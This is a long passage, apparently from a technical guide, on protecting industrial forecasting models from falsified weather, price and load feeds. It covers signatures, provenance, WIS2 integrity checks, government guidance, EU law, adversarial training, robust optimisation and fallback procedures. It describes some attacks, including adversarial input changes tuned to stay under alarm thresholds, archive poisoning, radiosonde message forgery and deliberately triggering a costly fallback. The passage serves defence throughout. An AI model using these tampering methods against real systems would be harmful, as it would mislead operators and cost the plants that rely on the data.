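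The alterations may not have been small either. On the US regional data, the average squared alteration was 2.4 times the variance of the load for one attack and 11.5 times for the other. A typical alteration would be about 1.6 times the load's standard deviation for the first attack and 3.4 times for the second. A few nearly constant series could have inflated these averages, but if the figures are typical, the test provides little evidence about changes that a person would find plausible.

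*Detect, Repair and Audit* assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works but not its exact settings. But neither attack in its experiments uses that knowledge. One is the query attack that Liu and colleagues developed for language models, which was also the main attack in Ma and colleagues' tests. The other generates realistic-looking anomalies. Both detectors have therefore done well against attackers who ignore them but have hardly been tested against attackers who try to evade them.

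The hydrogen plant can't use Ma and colleagues' method directly, because its small network needs a fixed set of inputs. It could instead compare the network's price forecast with one from a simple linear model that uses the same feeds. Changes tuned to the network's weaknesses would probably move the two forecasts apart. An attacker who knew about the comparison would have to shift both forecasts by about the same amount, which should limit the changes they could make. The plant can measure how much by repeating its attack test with this restriction added.

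### Why an alarm seldom proves intent

All these tests flag unusual values, which can come from ordinary errors, faults and drift as well as attacks. In the example with 50 feeds, the chance that an alarm was caused by an attack was below 1%, so a 1% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that 99% of alarms are attacks.

The cause of data contamination may not matter for the forecast itself. A US government cybersecurity programme funded *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting* (Yue, Hong and Wang, 2019), but the purpose of the work was to keep load forecasts accurate when the data is contaminated. A plant that wants to accuse someone, or to know whether the problem will return, also needs to know the cause.

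Errors that consistently harm the plant are one clue to manipulation. Suppose a plant receives 20 alarms because its usual wind forecast differs from a second supplier's. Judged by later prices, the usual forecast led to the more expensive schedule 16 times. If the suppliers are equally good, a count of 16 or more would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. But a worse model at the usual supplier could produce the same pattern.

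System logs can provide stronger evidence. *Detect, Repair and Audit* tested a language model that reads the logs of power-grid equipment and must cite log entries for every alarm. The model found 14 of 18 simulated attacks and raised five false alarms in 30 days. Those attacks targeted the control equipment and its communications, so they left traces in the operator's logs. But if someone at a forecasting firm changes a figure before sending it, the plant's logs will show a normal download, and the useful record will be at the forecasting firm.

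## Securing the supplier, the connection and the stored data

The hydrogen plant can use its contract with a forecasting firm to get access to the firm's change records. It can also ask the firm to sign each file, so that nobody can alter the file without the plant noticing. These measures show where a wind forecast came from and whether it changed on the way, but not whether it is right.

### What each measure proves

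At the start of an *encrypted connection*, the supplier's server identifies itself with a certificate, in which a trusted organisation confirms that the server belongs to the holder of the web address. Encryption then stops anyone in between from reading the file or changing it unnoticed. It does not detect changes made before the file is sent, so if an intruder has already changed 24 GW to 30 GW on the server, the plant receives the altered figure.

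The certificate also proves only who controls the address today. The NSA and its partner agencies describe an attack in which someone buys expired web addresses that a training set still links to, then replaces the data there. An effective attack on one image collection could cost as little as $60. A plant faces the same risk if a small supplier closes and its address lapses. The new owner can get a valid certificate, and the plant's download program will accept it.

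A *checksum* is a short code calculated from a file. With a modern cryptographic checksum, or hash, nobody can feasibly make a different file that gives the same code, so a matching code shows that the file has not changed since the code was calculated. But if the supplier keeps the code on the same server as the file, an intruder can replace both, so the plant should get the code by a separate route.

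The supplier creates a *digital signature* by calculating a code from the file with a private key that only the supplier holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The check works equally well on a copy from a reseller or an archive. The signature does not protect the plant if an intruder steals the private key or changes the forecast before the supplier's software signs it.

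*Provenance* is a record of where data came from and what people or programs did to it. For a wind forecast, the record might list the weather model run, the turbine data and the employee who corrected the evening figure. The NSA recommends a signed ledger in which people can add entries but can't alter old ones. This would show when a figure changed from 24 to 30, though an insider could still enter a false reason for the change. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, methods for showing every change since a dataset's creation are still in development, so few suppliers are likely to offer a complete record yet.

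The table shows whether each measure would stop or reveal a false value introduced at four points.

| Measure | Instrument | Supplier's systems | Connection | Operator's own store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | No | No | Yes | No |
| Checksum from a separate route | No | Only changes made after the supplier calculated it | Yes | Yes, if the intruder can't also change the checksum |
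| Digital signature | No | Only changes made after signing | Yes | Yes, if the plant keeps the signed original |
| Provenance record | Rarely | Yes, if every change creates an entry | Only if it includes checksums or signatures | Yes, if the plant keeps its own record |

The first column is the weakest because a signature would still be valid on a false reading, such as the suspicious 22 °C at Charles de Gaulle airport.

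### Forged messages from weather balloons

Signatures and similar codes can still help near the instrument, where someone might forge its messages. Weather balloons carry radiosondes, small devices that measure temperature, pressure, humidity and wind and radio the readings to a ground station. Vaisala, which makes radiosondes, reports in its technical paper *Radiosonde message authentication* that more than 800 sites launch over 400,000 of them a year.

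Each message traditionally ends with a checksum that catches radio errors. Calculating it requires no secret, so anyone who knows the format can produce a correct checksum for a false message. The security researcher Paz Hameiri demonstrated this in 2023 by altering messages in real time. He estimated that his equipment cost less than $100 and would work from up to 100 km away.

Vaisala recommends relying on a *message authentication code* instead of the checksum. It works like a checksum but needs a secret key. The ground station creates a random key before each launch and passes it to the radiosonde. Both calculate the code for every message, and the station rejects any message whose code doesn't match. The full code is 32 bytes long, but the radiosonde can shorten it to 8 bytes to save space. A forger who guesses an 8-byte code has about one chance in 18 quintillion of being right.

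A digital signature would take 64 bytes and more computing power. It would also put a private key inside a device that later falls to the ground, where a finder might extract it. In the scheme that Vaisala considers, a station might use the same key pair for a month or a year, so a stolen key would remain useful, whereas a key for a single flight is useless after landing.

Signatures have an advantage over authentication codes because anyone can check them with the public key. With an authentication code, only the ground station can check the message, so a weather centre that receives the readings later has to trust the station. Vaisala sells radiosondes and ground stations and has a commercial interest in better security, but its technical point about checksums doesn't depend on that interest.

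### One wind forecast from request to use

Suppose the plant buys a day-ahead wind forecast from a supplier that signs each file. The plant downloads the forecast at 9 a.m. and must submit its bids by noon. The table traces one file.

| Step | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The program contacts the supplier | The certificate is valid for the supplier's address | End the connection and alert staff |
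| The file arrives | The signature matches the public key that the supplier handed over when the contract began | Set the file aside and call the supplier on a known number |
| The program reads the dates | The file is for tomorrow and newer than the last one | Request it again, and treat the forecast as missing until a new file arrives |
| The program examines the values | They pass the plant's statistical checks | Ask a member of staff to review them |
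| The program saves the file | The saved copy has the same checksum as the file that arrived | Save it again and look for a fault |
| The price model reads the values | They match those in the signed original | Restore them from the original and find out who changed the database |
| The plant retrains the model | The whole archive matches the signed originals | Stop the training and audit the archive |

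The date check guards against an attacker who saves a genuine file on Monday and resends it on Tuesday. The signature is still valid, and if the weather has changed, the old forecast may mislead the plant as badly as a forged one. The supplier therefore has to include the issue time and forecast date in the signed part of the file.

The signature stops protecting the numbers once the plant's software extracts them from the signed file. The software may read 24 hourly values from a large weather file, convert their units and save the results in a database, where anyone with the password can change them. The plant can detect a change by keeping the signed file, repeating the extraction just before it plans and comparing the results with the database. An intruder who gains access to the signed file can't alter it without invalidating the signature, but can delete it. The plant should therefore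 keep a second copy in a store that the database password doesn't open.

Most failed checks will probably have ordinary causes, such as an expired certificate or a new key that the supplier forgot to announce. Engineers may be tempted to make the program retry without encryption so that the forecast still arrives. An attacker on the connection would then only have to make the first check fail to be able to alter the forecast.

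Strict checks can also leave the plant without a forecast. An attacker who can't forge a file can still damage it in transit so that the program rejects it. The plant needs a cutoff time, such as 11 a.m., at which it stops waiting and plans without the forecast.

Downloading at the same minute every day also helps an intruder at the supplier, because the false value has to be in place only briefly. The NSA describes a similar attack on Wikipedia, in which someone edits pages just before a scheduled copy. It recommends that such sites vary the order in which they copy pages, or freeze edits long enough for review. The plant can't freeze a weather forecast, but it can download the file again at irregular times before noon. If the 9 a.m. version differs from both an earlier and a later one, the plant can ask the supplier why.

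### Integrity checks in the global weather exchange

National weather services exchange data through a system called WIS2, run under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency. A weather service puts a file on its server and publishes a short message with a link to it. Computers called global brokers pass the message on. Others, called global caches, download the file, offer copies to users and publish new messages with links to those copies. A forecasting firm or a factory can also subscribe to the messages.

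The message standard, WMO (2024), recommends including a hash of the file in the message but does not require it, and presents the hash as a way to detect corruption during download. The standard allows links that use unencrypted HTTP or FTP, and it has no standard field for a signature. An intruder who can replace a file and publish messages from the same weather service can therefore supply a matching hash. The standard states, "No security considerations have been made for this standard."

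According to a draft test report, WMO (2025), a cache should reject a file that doesn't match the hash in the message. If the message contains no hash, the cache should accept the file as valid, and may add its own hash to the message it sends on. A user who finds a hash in a cache's message therefore can't assume that the weather service calculated it. If someone altered the file before the cache downloaded it, the added hash will match the altered file. The user can check whether the hash came from the weather service by looking for it in the service's original message.

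The same tests protect better against outsiders. A broker has to present a valid certificate, and the public login must let users read messages but not publish them. The broker should also ignore a weather service that publishes under another service's identifier. An outsider therefore can't simply announce a false forecast in the German weather service's name. The draft describes what the tests require, but it doesn't show that every broker and cache in operation meets those requirements.

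The WMO's guide for users and publishers says that encrypted connections are strongly preferred in WIS2 but not required. It also says that the logins brokers use to connect to weather services "should not be considered confidential or secret". That is harmless only if each weather service restricts those logins to read-only access.

A plant or its supplier can be stricter than the standard by refusing unencrypted links and files without a hash from the weather service, though it may lose some data. Downloading a file from two caches adds little protection if the original is false, because both caches copy it.

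The guide says that caches normally delete files after 24 hours. That is too soon for an investigation that begins when measured wind output arrives the next day, so users have to save the original files and messages themselves.

### Guidance written mainly for training data

The NSA guidance of May 2025, written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers data used to train and operate AI. The agencies ask organisations to use authoritative sources where they can and to log the path that data follows. Publishers should digitally sign the original data, and anyone who later changes it should sign the new version. The agencies recommend signature methods that a future quantum computer couldn't break. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify formally that the data contains no known compromised material.

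This advice suits the plant's archive well. If the plant signs each day's feeds on arrival and stores corrections as new entries, last year's wind forecasts will no longer match their signatures if someone edits them. The agencies advise checking the database's certificate before each training run and abandoning the run if the check fails. But the plant's signature proves only what the plant received, so it does not show whether the supplier sent a false value.

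Several of the recommendations fit live feeds poorly. A user can check each download of a published training set against a hash the publisher calculated months ago, but a new forecast has no earlier hash, so the supplier has to provide one with every file. A supplier can examine a fixed dataset before certifying it, but one that issues a forecast every few hours can realistically certify only its procedures. The agencies also suggest adding enough clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, which can't help when the input is a single new wind forecast.

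They also advise against storing suspicious data. For a feed, it seems better to keep a suspicious file but store it separately from the training archive, because it may be the only evidence of an attack or may turn out to be a correct forecast of a record storm.

The Australian Signals Directorate's October 2025 guidance concentrates on suppliers. The agency asks organisations to review a supplier's security practices, handling of known weaknesses and track record, and to keep monitoring the supplier afterwards. It considers prevention often more effective than detection for data. A 1 °C shift in a temperature forecast is difficult to detect, which supports that view.

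The Australian guidance also suggests training several models on different datasets and comparing them, because a model trained on compromised data may give noticeably different results. This is meant as a check on training data, but a plant can adapt it to live feeds. For example, the plant could train a second price model that doesn't use the purchased wind forecast. The second model would be less accurate, but a sudden gap between the two would give staff a reason to check the wind feed.

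*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the guidance that applies most directly to factories and utilities. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. However, the advice on data is mostly about what the plant itself produces, including who can see its pressure readings and where a vendor stores them.

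One recommendation is to send data out of the control network to an AI system without giving that system lasting access to the network. A weather feed brings data into the network instead, but an operator can apply the same idea by downloading the feed on a separate computer, checking it there and passing on only the 24 values that the scheduler needs. This prevents an infected file from reaching the control network directly, but it doesn't stop false values that look plausible.

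CISA also warns that a foreign government may order companies in its country to act against a customer's interests. CISA is discussing access to the customer's data, but the warning applies to forecasts too, because a government that can give orders to a forecasting firm can have its forecasts altered without breaking into its systems.

### What to ask a supplier for

A plant can use contracts to obtain information that no technical check will provide. The table compares what the plant can expect from a commercial supplier and from free public data.

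| Term | Commercial supplier | Free public data |
|---|---|---|
| Names of upstream sources | Realistic, perhaps in confidence | Sometimes published, but not negotiable |
| Notice of changes | Realistic | Public announcements at best |
| Notice of breaches and false data | Realistic, with a deadline in hours | No individual promise |
| Signed delivery | Realistic for a large customer, harder for a small one | Only if the publisher already signs its data |
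| Archived originals | Realistic | Depends on the publisher |

If a supplier regards its sources as a trade secret, the plant can ask a narrower question, such as whether the supplier's forecast uses the same weather model as the public one. The answer is enough to decide whether one forecast can be used to check the other.

Advance notice of changes helps the plant detect manipulation as well as plan. If the supplier switches to a new weather model, the usual size of the forecast errors may change, and the plant's alarm thresholds will then no longer fit. A month's notice, with both versions available throughout, would give the plant time to reset them.

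The contract should set a deadline in hours for reporting breaches and name a contact who answers in the morning, because "without delay" is too vague for a plant that buys electricity at noon. It should also require the supplier to report false data even if the cause isn't yet known. CISA similarly asks AI vendors to report signs that their product can give improper advice, as well as ordinary software weaknesses. The supplier's notice should list the affected files so that the plant can remove them from its training data.

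Signing a file takes little computing, but the supplier has to protect the private key and may not want to change its service for one customer. If it refuses, the plant can ask for a daily list of file hashes, sent from a system that the download server can't control. This is weaker than a signature, but an intruder would have to break into both systems to change a file undetected.

The supplier should keep the exact files it sent to this plant, since it may prepare a different file for each customer. A plant that retrains its model on two years of data needs at least two years of those files. The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests audit rights and continuity requirements. A national utility may get the right to inspect a forecasting firm, but a small factory will probably have to accept an outside auditor's report.

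Free data usually comes without a contract that could include these terms. According to the WMO's guide, core weather data, which countries consider essential for protecting life and property, is free to use without conditions, but it comes with few promises to users. The WMO's test report gives brokers and caches an availability goal of 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year, and describes the goal as "not a contractual target".

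ENTSO-E's platform does better on two of the terms because it names its data providers and keeps an archive. A plant that needs more from public data can pay a reseller to store and sign each file on arrival, though the signature would prove only what the reseller downloaded.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. Both attacks can arrive through a data feed, but the article doesn't prescribe signatures or any other specific check on outside data.

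Few industrial forecasting tools are likely to count as high-risk. The Act's list includes safety components used to manage the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The hydrogen plant's price model only decides when to buy power, so it probably isn't covered. A tool that controls how a utility restores power after a blackout is more likely to qualify, because its failure could endanger people.

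The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system. An operator that builds a high-risk tool for its own use can also be a provider. An operator that buys one has a narrower duty under Article 26 to make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A carefully falsified wind forecast could appear to meet both conditions.

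The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical infrastructure, comes closer to covering data feeds because Article 21 requires companies to manage security risks in their relationships with direct suppliers and service providers. The directive lists hydrogen production as part of the energy sector, so it probably covers the example plant if the company is large enough. The exact duties depend on each country's law.

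NIS2 doesn't mention weather or price feeds. A firm that sells the plant a daily wind forecast looks like a direct service provider, so the plant should include it in its supplier reviews. The weather centre whose data that firm uses is not a direct supplier. It is less clear whether a free platform such as ENTSO-E's counts as one, because the plant downloads its data without buying anything.

In the United States, the reliability standard CIP-013 requires many grid companies to manage cybersecurity risks from the vendors of their control systems. The companies must plan how to verify the integrity and origin of software and patches. A temperature forecast is not software or a patch, so the standard doesn't appear to require the same check on the data that enters a load forecast.

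## Limiting the damage a false value can do

Some false values will pass every check, so an operator also has to limit how much harm these values can do. One way is to combine several sources, so that no single feed determines the forecast.

### Combining sources

Suppose a utility receives three temperature forecasts for the same hour: 21.0, 21.6 and 22.0 °C. If someone raises the first to 30 °C, the mean rises by 3.0 °C, but the median, or middle value, rises by only 0.4 °C, from 21.6 to 22.0. The median stays between the two unaltered forecasts however extreme the false value is.

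If the first two forecasts share an upstream source, someone who tampers with that source could raise both by 3 °C. The utility would then receive 24.0, 24.6 and 22.0 °C. The median would rise by 2.4 °C and the mean by only 2.0 °C, so the median would give less protection than the mean in this case.

The median works only while fewer than half of the feeds are false. The utility needs three independent origins to withstand false data from one of them, and five to withstand false data from two. Its three feeds come from only two origins, so if those disagree, the utility knows that something is wrong but not which origin to believe. The feeds also need separate download programs and passwords, because one false setting in a shared program could alter all of them.

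Even with three independent feeds, an attacker has more freedom on days when the two genuine forecasts are far apart. If they are 19 and 24 °C, whoever controls the third can put the median anywhere between them. The median is also less accurate than the mean on ordinary days. Its typical error is about 16% larger if the three forecasts are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed.

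### Training a model to react less to false inputs

*Adversarial training* teaches a forecasting model to give the right answer when its inputs are wrong. In each round, the training program attacks the current version of the model, finding the most harmful change to each example within a set budget. It then adjusts the model to predict the true outcome from the altered inputs:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

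Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for the inputs, δ for the change to those inputs, *y* for the true outcome and L for the error. The program must calculate new changes in every round because the old ones lose their effect as the model improves.

Heinrich and colleagues retrained both of their wind power models this way. Tang (2021), in *Lasso Based Schemes for Solar Energy Forecasting*, did the same with a neural network that predicts sunlight at a solar plant in Zhejiang, China. The table shows each model's error before and after adversarial training. The wind errors are percentages of installed capacity.

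| Model | Error on true data | Error under attack | Share of forecasts under attack at which training breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power, all of Germany | 5.2% → 6.2% | 46.2% → 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Wind power, single farm | 12.9% → 13.2% | 15.3% → 15.0% | 52% |
| Sunlight, Zhejiang | 22 → 56 W/m² | 94 → 64 W/m² | 52% |

The last column assumes that every unit of error does the same harm. The training adds about one point of error to the German model's ordinary forecasts and removes 38 points from attacked ones, so it is worthwhile if an attacker alters more than one forecast in 40. If the harm rises with the square of the error, the threshold falls to one in 185. For the other two models, the training is worthwhile only if an attacker alters about half of all forecasts, which no operator should expect.

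The retrained solar model did particularly poorly. Its error on true data was larger than the 50 W/m² that the original model reached under the weaker of Tang's two attacks. The comparison is rough, because the errors under attack cover one week in January and those on true data cover the whole year. Tang's attacker could also alter the month, hour and minute, which an operator can take from its own clock. Removing such inputs from outside control does not reduce accuracy, so it should come before any retraining.

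*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) reports that adversarial training cut load-forecast error under attack by more than half and raised the error on true data by 1%. It is unclear from the study's conclusion whether the increase was one percentage point or 1% of the previous error. Good load models have an average error of only about 1.5%, so an increase of a full percentage point would make them much worse.

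The attacker in these studies has a fixed limit on how much it can change the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) argues that real attackers are limited instead by the risk of detection. Its attacker knows the model and the alarm threshold, and stops increasing the changes just before the alarm would go off. Training against this attacker reduced the error under attack by up to 10%, a much smaller reduction than for the German wind model. An operator that trains this way should retrain whenever it moves the threshold, since a higher threshold lets through larger changes than the model was trained on.

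Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that the program didn't try. Heinrich and colleagues could still steer some individual forecasts of the retrained German model. A *certifiably robust* model comes with a proof that no change within the budget can move the forecast further than a stated amount. Such a proof is easy for a linear model with three inputs, but Imgrund and colleagues write that no certifiably robust models are available yet for weather forecasting. Heinrich and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem for regional wind power by adding up forecasts for single farms, which were already hard to mislead. They haven't tested whether the sum would be as accurate as a forecast from weather maps.

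### Learning from a falsified archive

Adversarial training deals with false inputs to a finished model. If someone has falsified the archive the model is trained on, *robust regression* can limit what the model learns from it. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors, so a point ten units off counts a hundred times as much as a point one unit off. Robust methods reduce the influence of distant points. A simple one minimises the sum of absolute errors, which amounts to predicting the median load for given conditions instead of the mean.

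In the earlier example of a poisoned archive, an attacker raises 30% of the past load values by 20%, and ordinary regression forecasts about 6% too high. Forecasting with the median instead gives a value only about 1.1% too high, if the true loads under the same conditions vary with a standard deviation of 2%. For a load of 8,000 MW, this reduces the error from 480 MW to about 90 MW. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* applies a more elaborate robust method to a standard linear load model under attacks of this kind.

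A patient attacker can avoid creating outliers, for example by raising every past value by 1%. Least-squares and robust regression will then both forecast 1% too high. Robust methods also need more data. When errors are clean and normally distributed, minimising absolute errors takes about 57% more data than least squares to reach the same precision. Robust methods may also treat a real cold spell as an outlier and learn too little from it, so the operator should test the model separately on record days.

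### Planning for more than one forecast

An ordinary optimiser treats the forecast as correct. *Robust optimisation* chooses the plan with the lowest cost in the worst case within a set of possible prices, U:

minimise over x the maximum of c · x, for all prices c in U

Whether this helps depends on the choice of U. The plant in the earlier example needs 4 MWh over four hours, at forecast prices of €40, €60, €80 and €100. If U lets each price differ from the forecast by up to €10, the worst case for every plan is that all four prices are €10 higher. Every plan then costs €40 more, and the optimiser chooses the same one as before.

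A more useful set limits the sum of the hourly price increases, for example to €80. The worst case is then an €80 increase in the hour when the plant uses the most electricity.

| Plan (MWh per hour) | Bill at forecast prices | Bill in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | €240 | €360 |
| 1.17, 1.17, 1.17, 0.5 | €260 | €353 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | €280 | €360 |

The second plan, the robust one, avoids the most expensive hour without relying on the order of the other three. With a limit below €60, the optimiser would follow the forecast fully, and above €120 it would run the plant steadily.

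Robust optimisation is more valuable where a forecast sets one of the optimiser's limits. The factory in the earlier example has a 1.5 MW grid connection and expects 0.5 MW from its solar roof. If it plans for solar output 0.4 MW below the forecast, it schedules 1.6 MW of machinery instead of 2 MW, and a false forecast that overstates solar output by up to 0.4 MW can't overload the connection.

Chao and colleagues write that planners used to apply robust optimisation to restoring power after blackouts, but began to use AI forecasts instead because the load after a blackout proved hard to model. A utility can combine the two by taking the forecast as the centre of a range and checking that the plan works at both ends. In one of Chao and colleagues' simulated islands, the plan failed when the forecast was 0.8% too low, so a check at 2% above and below would have exposed the weakness.

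### How far the schedule may follow a forecast

A simpler measure is to narrow the range the optimiser may use. With its normal range of 0.5 to 1.5 MWh per hour, the four-hour plant saves €40 compared with steady running if the forecast is accurate and loses €40 if it is fully reversed. If its operator narrows the range to between 0.75 and 1.25 MWh, the best schedule costs €260 and the worst €300, so the saving and the loss both fall to €20.

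The narrower range halves both the saving from a correct forecast and the loss from a reversed one, so it does not improve the plant's odds. If an attacker reversed the forecast on one day in ten, the plant would still save an average of €32 a day with the full range and €16 with the narrow one. The full range is better on average until the attacker reverses the forecast on half of all days, after which steady running is better than either. Narrowing the range makes sense only if a large loss would hurt the company more than many small savings would help it.

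The operator can set the limit according to how much it could lose before somebody notices. If managers compare the real bill with the cost of steady running once a week, a reversed forecast can cost the plant €40 a day for seven days, or €280. A company that can accept a loss of only €140 can either halve the range or check twice as often. Checking more often is usually better because it does not reduce the savings.

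Kortmann and Cramer's results give little reason to narrow the schedule's range to protect against small changes. When they varied the spare capacity of their invented process, the more flexible versions outperformed the less flexible ones until the attacker's budget passed about 0.35, more than three times the largest change the researchers consider plausible. A limit on the schedule therefore mainly protects against large changes that get through because a check fails or someone switches it off.

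Another rule limits the schedule only when forecast prices are close together. The operator might ignore price differences below €15 and split consumption evenly between the hours concerned. In the earlier example, false middle prices of €71 and €69 instead of €60 and €80 made the plant swap two hours and lose €20. Under this rule, the plant uses 1 MWh in each hour and loses €10. To cause the full swap, the attacker would have to change the two prices by more than €35 in total, instead of just over €20. On days without manipulation, the rule costs at most €7.50 for such a pair of hours, and nothing if the prices are further apart.

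### What human approval can stop

A person who approves each plan can stop large or unusual actions, such as shutting down the hydrogen plant on an ordinary, windy Sunday. But a schedule that moves 25 MWh from mid-afternoon to early evening looks like any other, so the approver has no reason to refuse it.

The attacked solar forecasts in Tang's charts sometimes fall far below zero during the day, which is impossible for sunlight. A person or a one-line check would probably catch this. Tang nevertheless thinks a person would find the attack very hard to spot from the curves, partly because they still show no sunlight at night. Neither Tang nor Kortmann and Cramer tested false data on real operators, so how much people would notice remains a guess.

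People approving a plan can judge its consequences better than its input data. The screen should therefore show the proposed plan beside one made without the outside feed, with the difference in cost and the lowest level the tank will reach. What they review also matters, because a dispatcher who checked only the order of reconnection would have approved the failed restoration plans in Chao and colleagues' simulation.

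Someone who approves 365 normal schedules a year will probably stop reading them. If the software asks for approval only when the plans made with and without the feed differ by an unusual amount, say on the most extreme 5% of days, the approver sees about 18 a year and can spend time on each. An attacker who knows the trigger can stay below it, but only by accepting a smaller effect. If the approver doesn't answer before the auction closes, the software should use the plan made without the feed, so that an attacker can't avoid the check by choosing a morning when the approver is busy.

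### What to do about a suspect feed

The operator should decide the following steps in advance, because the hydrogen plant may have less than an hour between an alarm and the noon auction.

1. Switch to another source or to the *fallback schedule*, a plan that the plant can run without the suspect feed. The other source must not share an origin with the suspect one.

2. Stop all automatic retraining, including updates to alarm thresholds. If the plant has retrained since the feed was last known to be sound, it should go back to the older model.

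3. Keep the original data. Staff should copy the files as received, the download logs, the model version and the resulting schedule to a separate store before anyone requests a corrected file, which might overwrite the suspect one.

4. Tell the supplier, using a phone number from the contract and not one from the suspect message. The plant should give the file's checksum and the values in question, and ask whether the supplier's own copy matches and whether other customers received the same data.

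5. Review the decisions already made with the feed, starting with those that the plant can still change. It may have bought tomorrow's power already, but it can often trade the difference on the intraday market. For past days, it can rerun the optimiser with corrected data to find out what the false values cost.

6. Return to the feed only when it meets conditions set beforehand. The supplier should have found and fixed the cause, and the plant should have corrected its archive. If nobody finds the cause, the feed should first run alongside the replacement without affecting the plan. A few quiet days prove little, since detecting a 1 °C shift in the earlier temperature example took one to three weeks.

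Some systems must respond before a person can. *Detect, Repair and Audit* describes software that automatically repairs a rejected series of load readings. It finds a similar, clean stretch in the same customer's history and uses it to decide how much to smooth the suspect readings. This cut the squared error in the falsified readings by up to 83%, and detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average. The software keeps the original rejected readings out of its record of trusted data, so they can't influence later decisions through that record. The repair helps only if the detector rejects the readings, and smoothing is probably better at removing jagged changes than a steady rise of a few per cent. A plant that plans once a day has time to use a second source instead.

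### When the attacker wants the fallback

The obvious fallback for the hydrogen plant is to run steadily at 100 MW. In Kortmann and Cramer's simulation, following prices saved the plant €896,000 in November 2024, so each day of steady running would cost it about €30,000 in lost savings. The attack they consider plausible cost only about €1,400 a day, and even the large attack, with a budget of 0.5, cost about €26,000 a day. An attacker could therefore do more damage with an absurd wind forecast that sets off the alarm and triggers the fallback than with a carefully hidden one, and wouldn't need to know anything about the price model.

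The best protection is a cheaper fallback. The plant could plan with the average price curve of recent days of the same type, such as working days, calculated from published auction results. If this kept half of the savings, a day on the fallback would cost €15,000 instead of €30,000. The plant should also replace only the suspect feed where it can. A price model trained without the wind forecast would be less accurate, but it could still use the load and solar forecasts.

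Requiring a second sign of trouble before switching makes the fallback harder for an attacker to trigger, but it delays the response to a real attack. How long to wait depends on the harm a false value could do. A false price costs the hydrogen plant a limited sum, so its operators can spend half an hour calling the supplier. A grid operator whose load forecast suddenly drops should start extra power stations first and investigate afterwards, because unneeded reserve only costs money.

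An attacker who has broken into the backup supplier may also block or visibly corrupt the main feed so that the plant switches to the backup's false data. The backup therefore needs the same checks as the main feed, even when the plant isn't using it.

Dropping a suspect feed also weakens the median. In the example with three temperature forecasts, the utility might discard the first after it jumps to 30 °C, leaving only 21.6 and 22.0 °C. If it averages these, an attacker who raises one by 3 °C moves the result by 1.5 °C. The utility should either keep a fourth feed in reserve or, when only two feeds remain, treat unusual disagreement between them as a reason to use the fallback.
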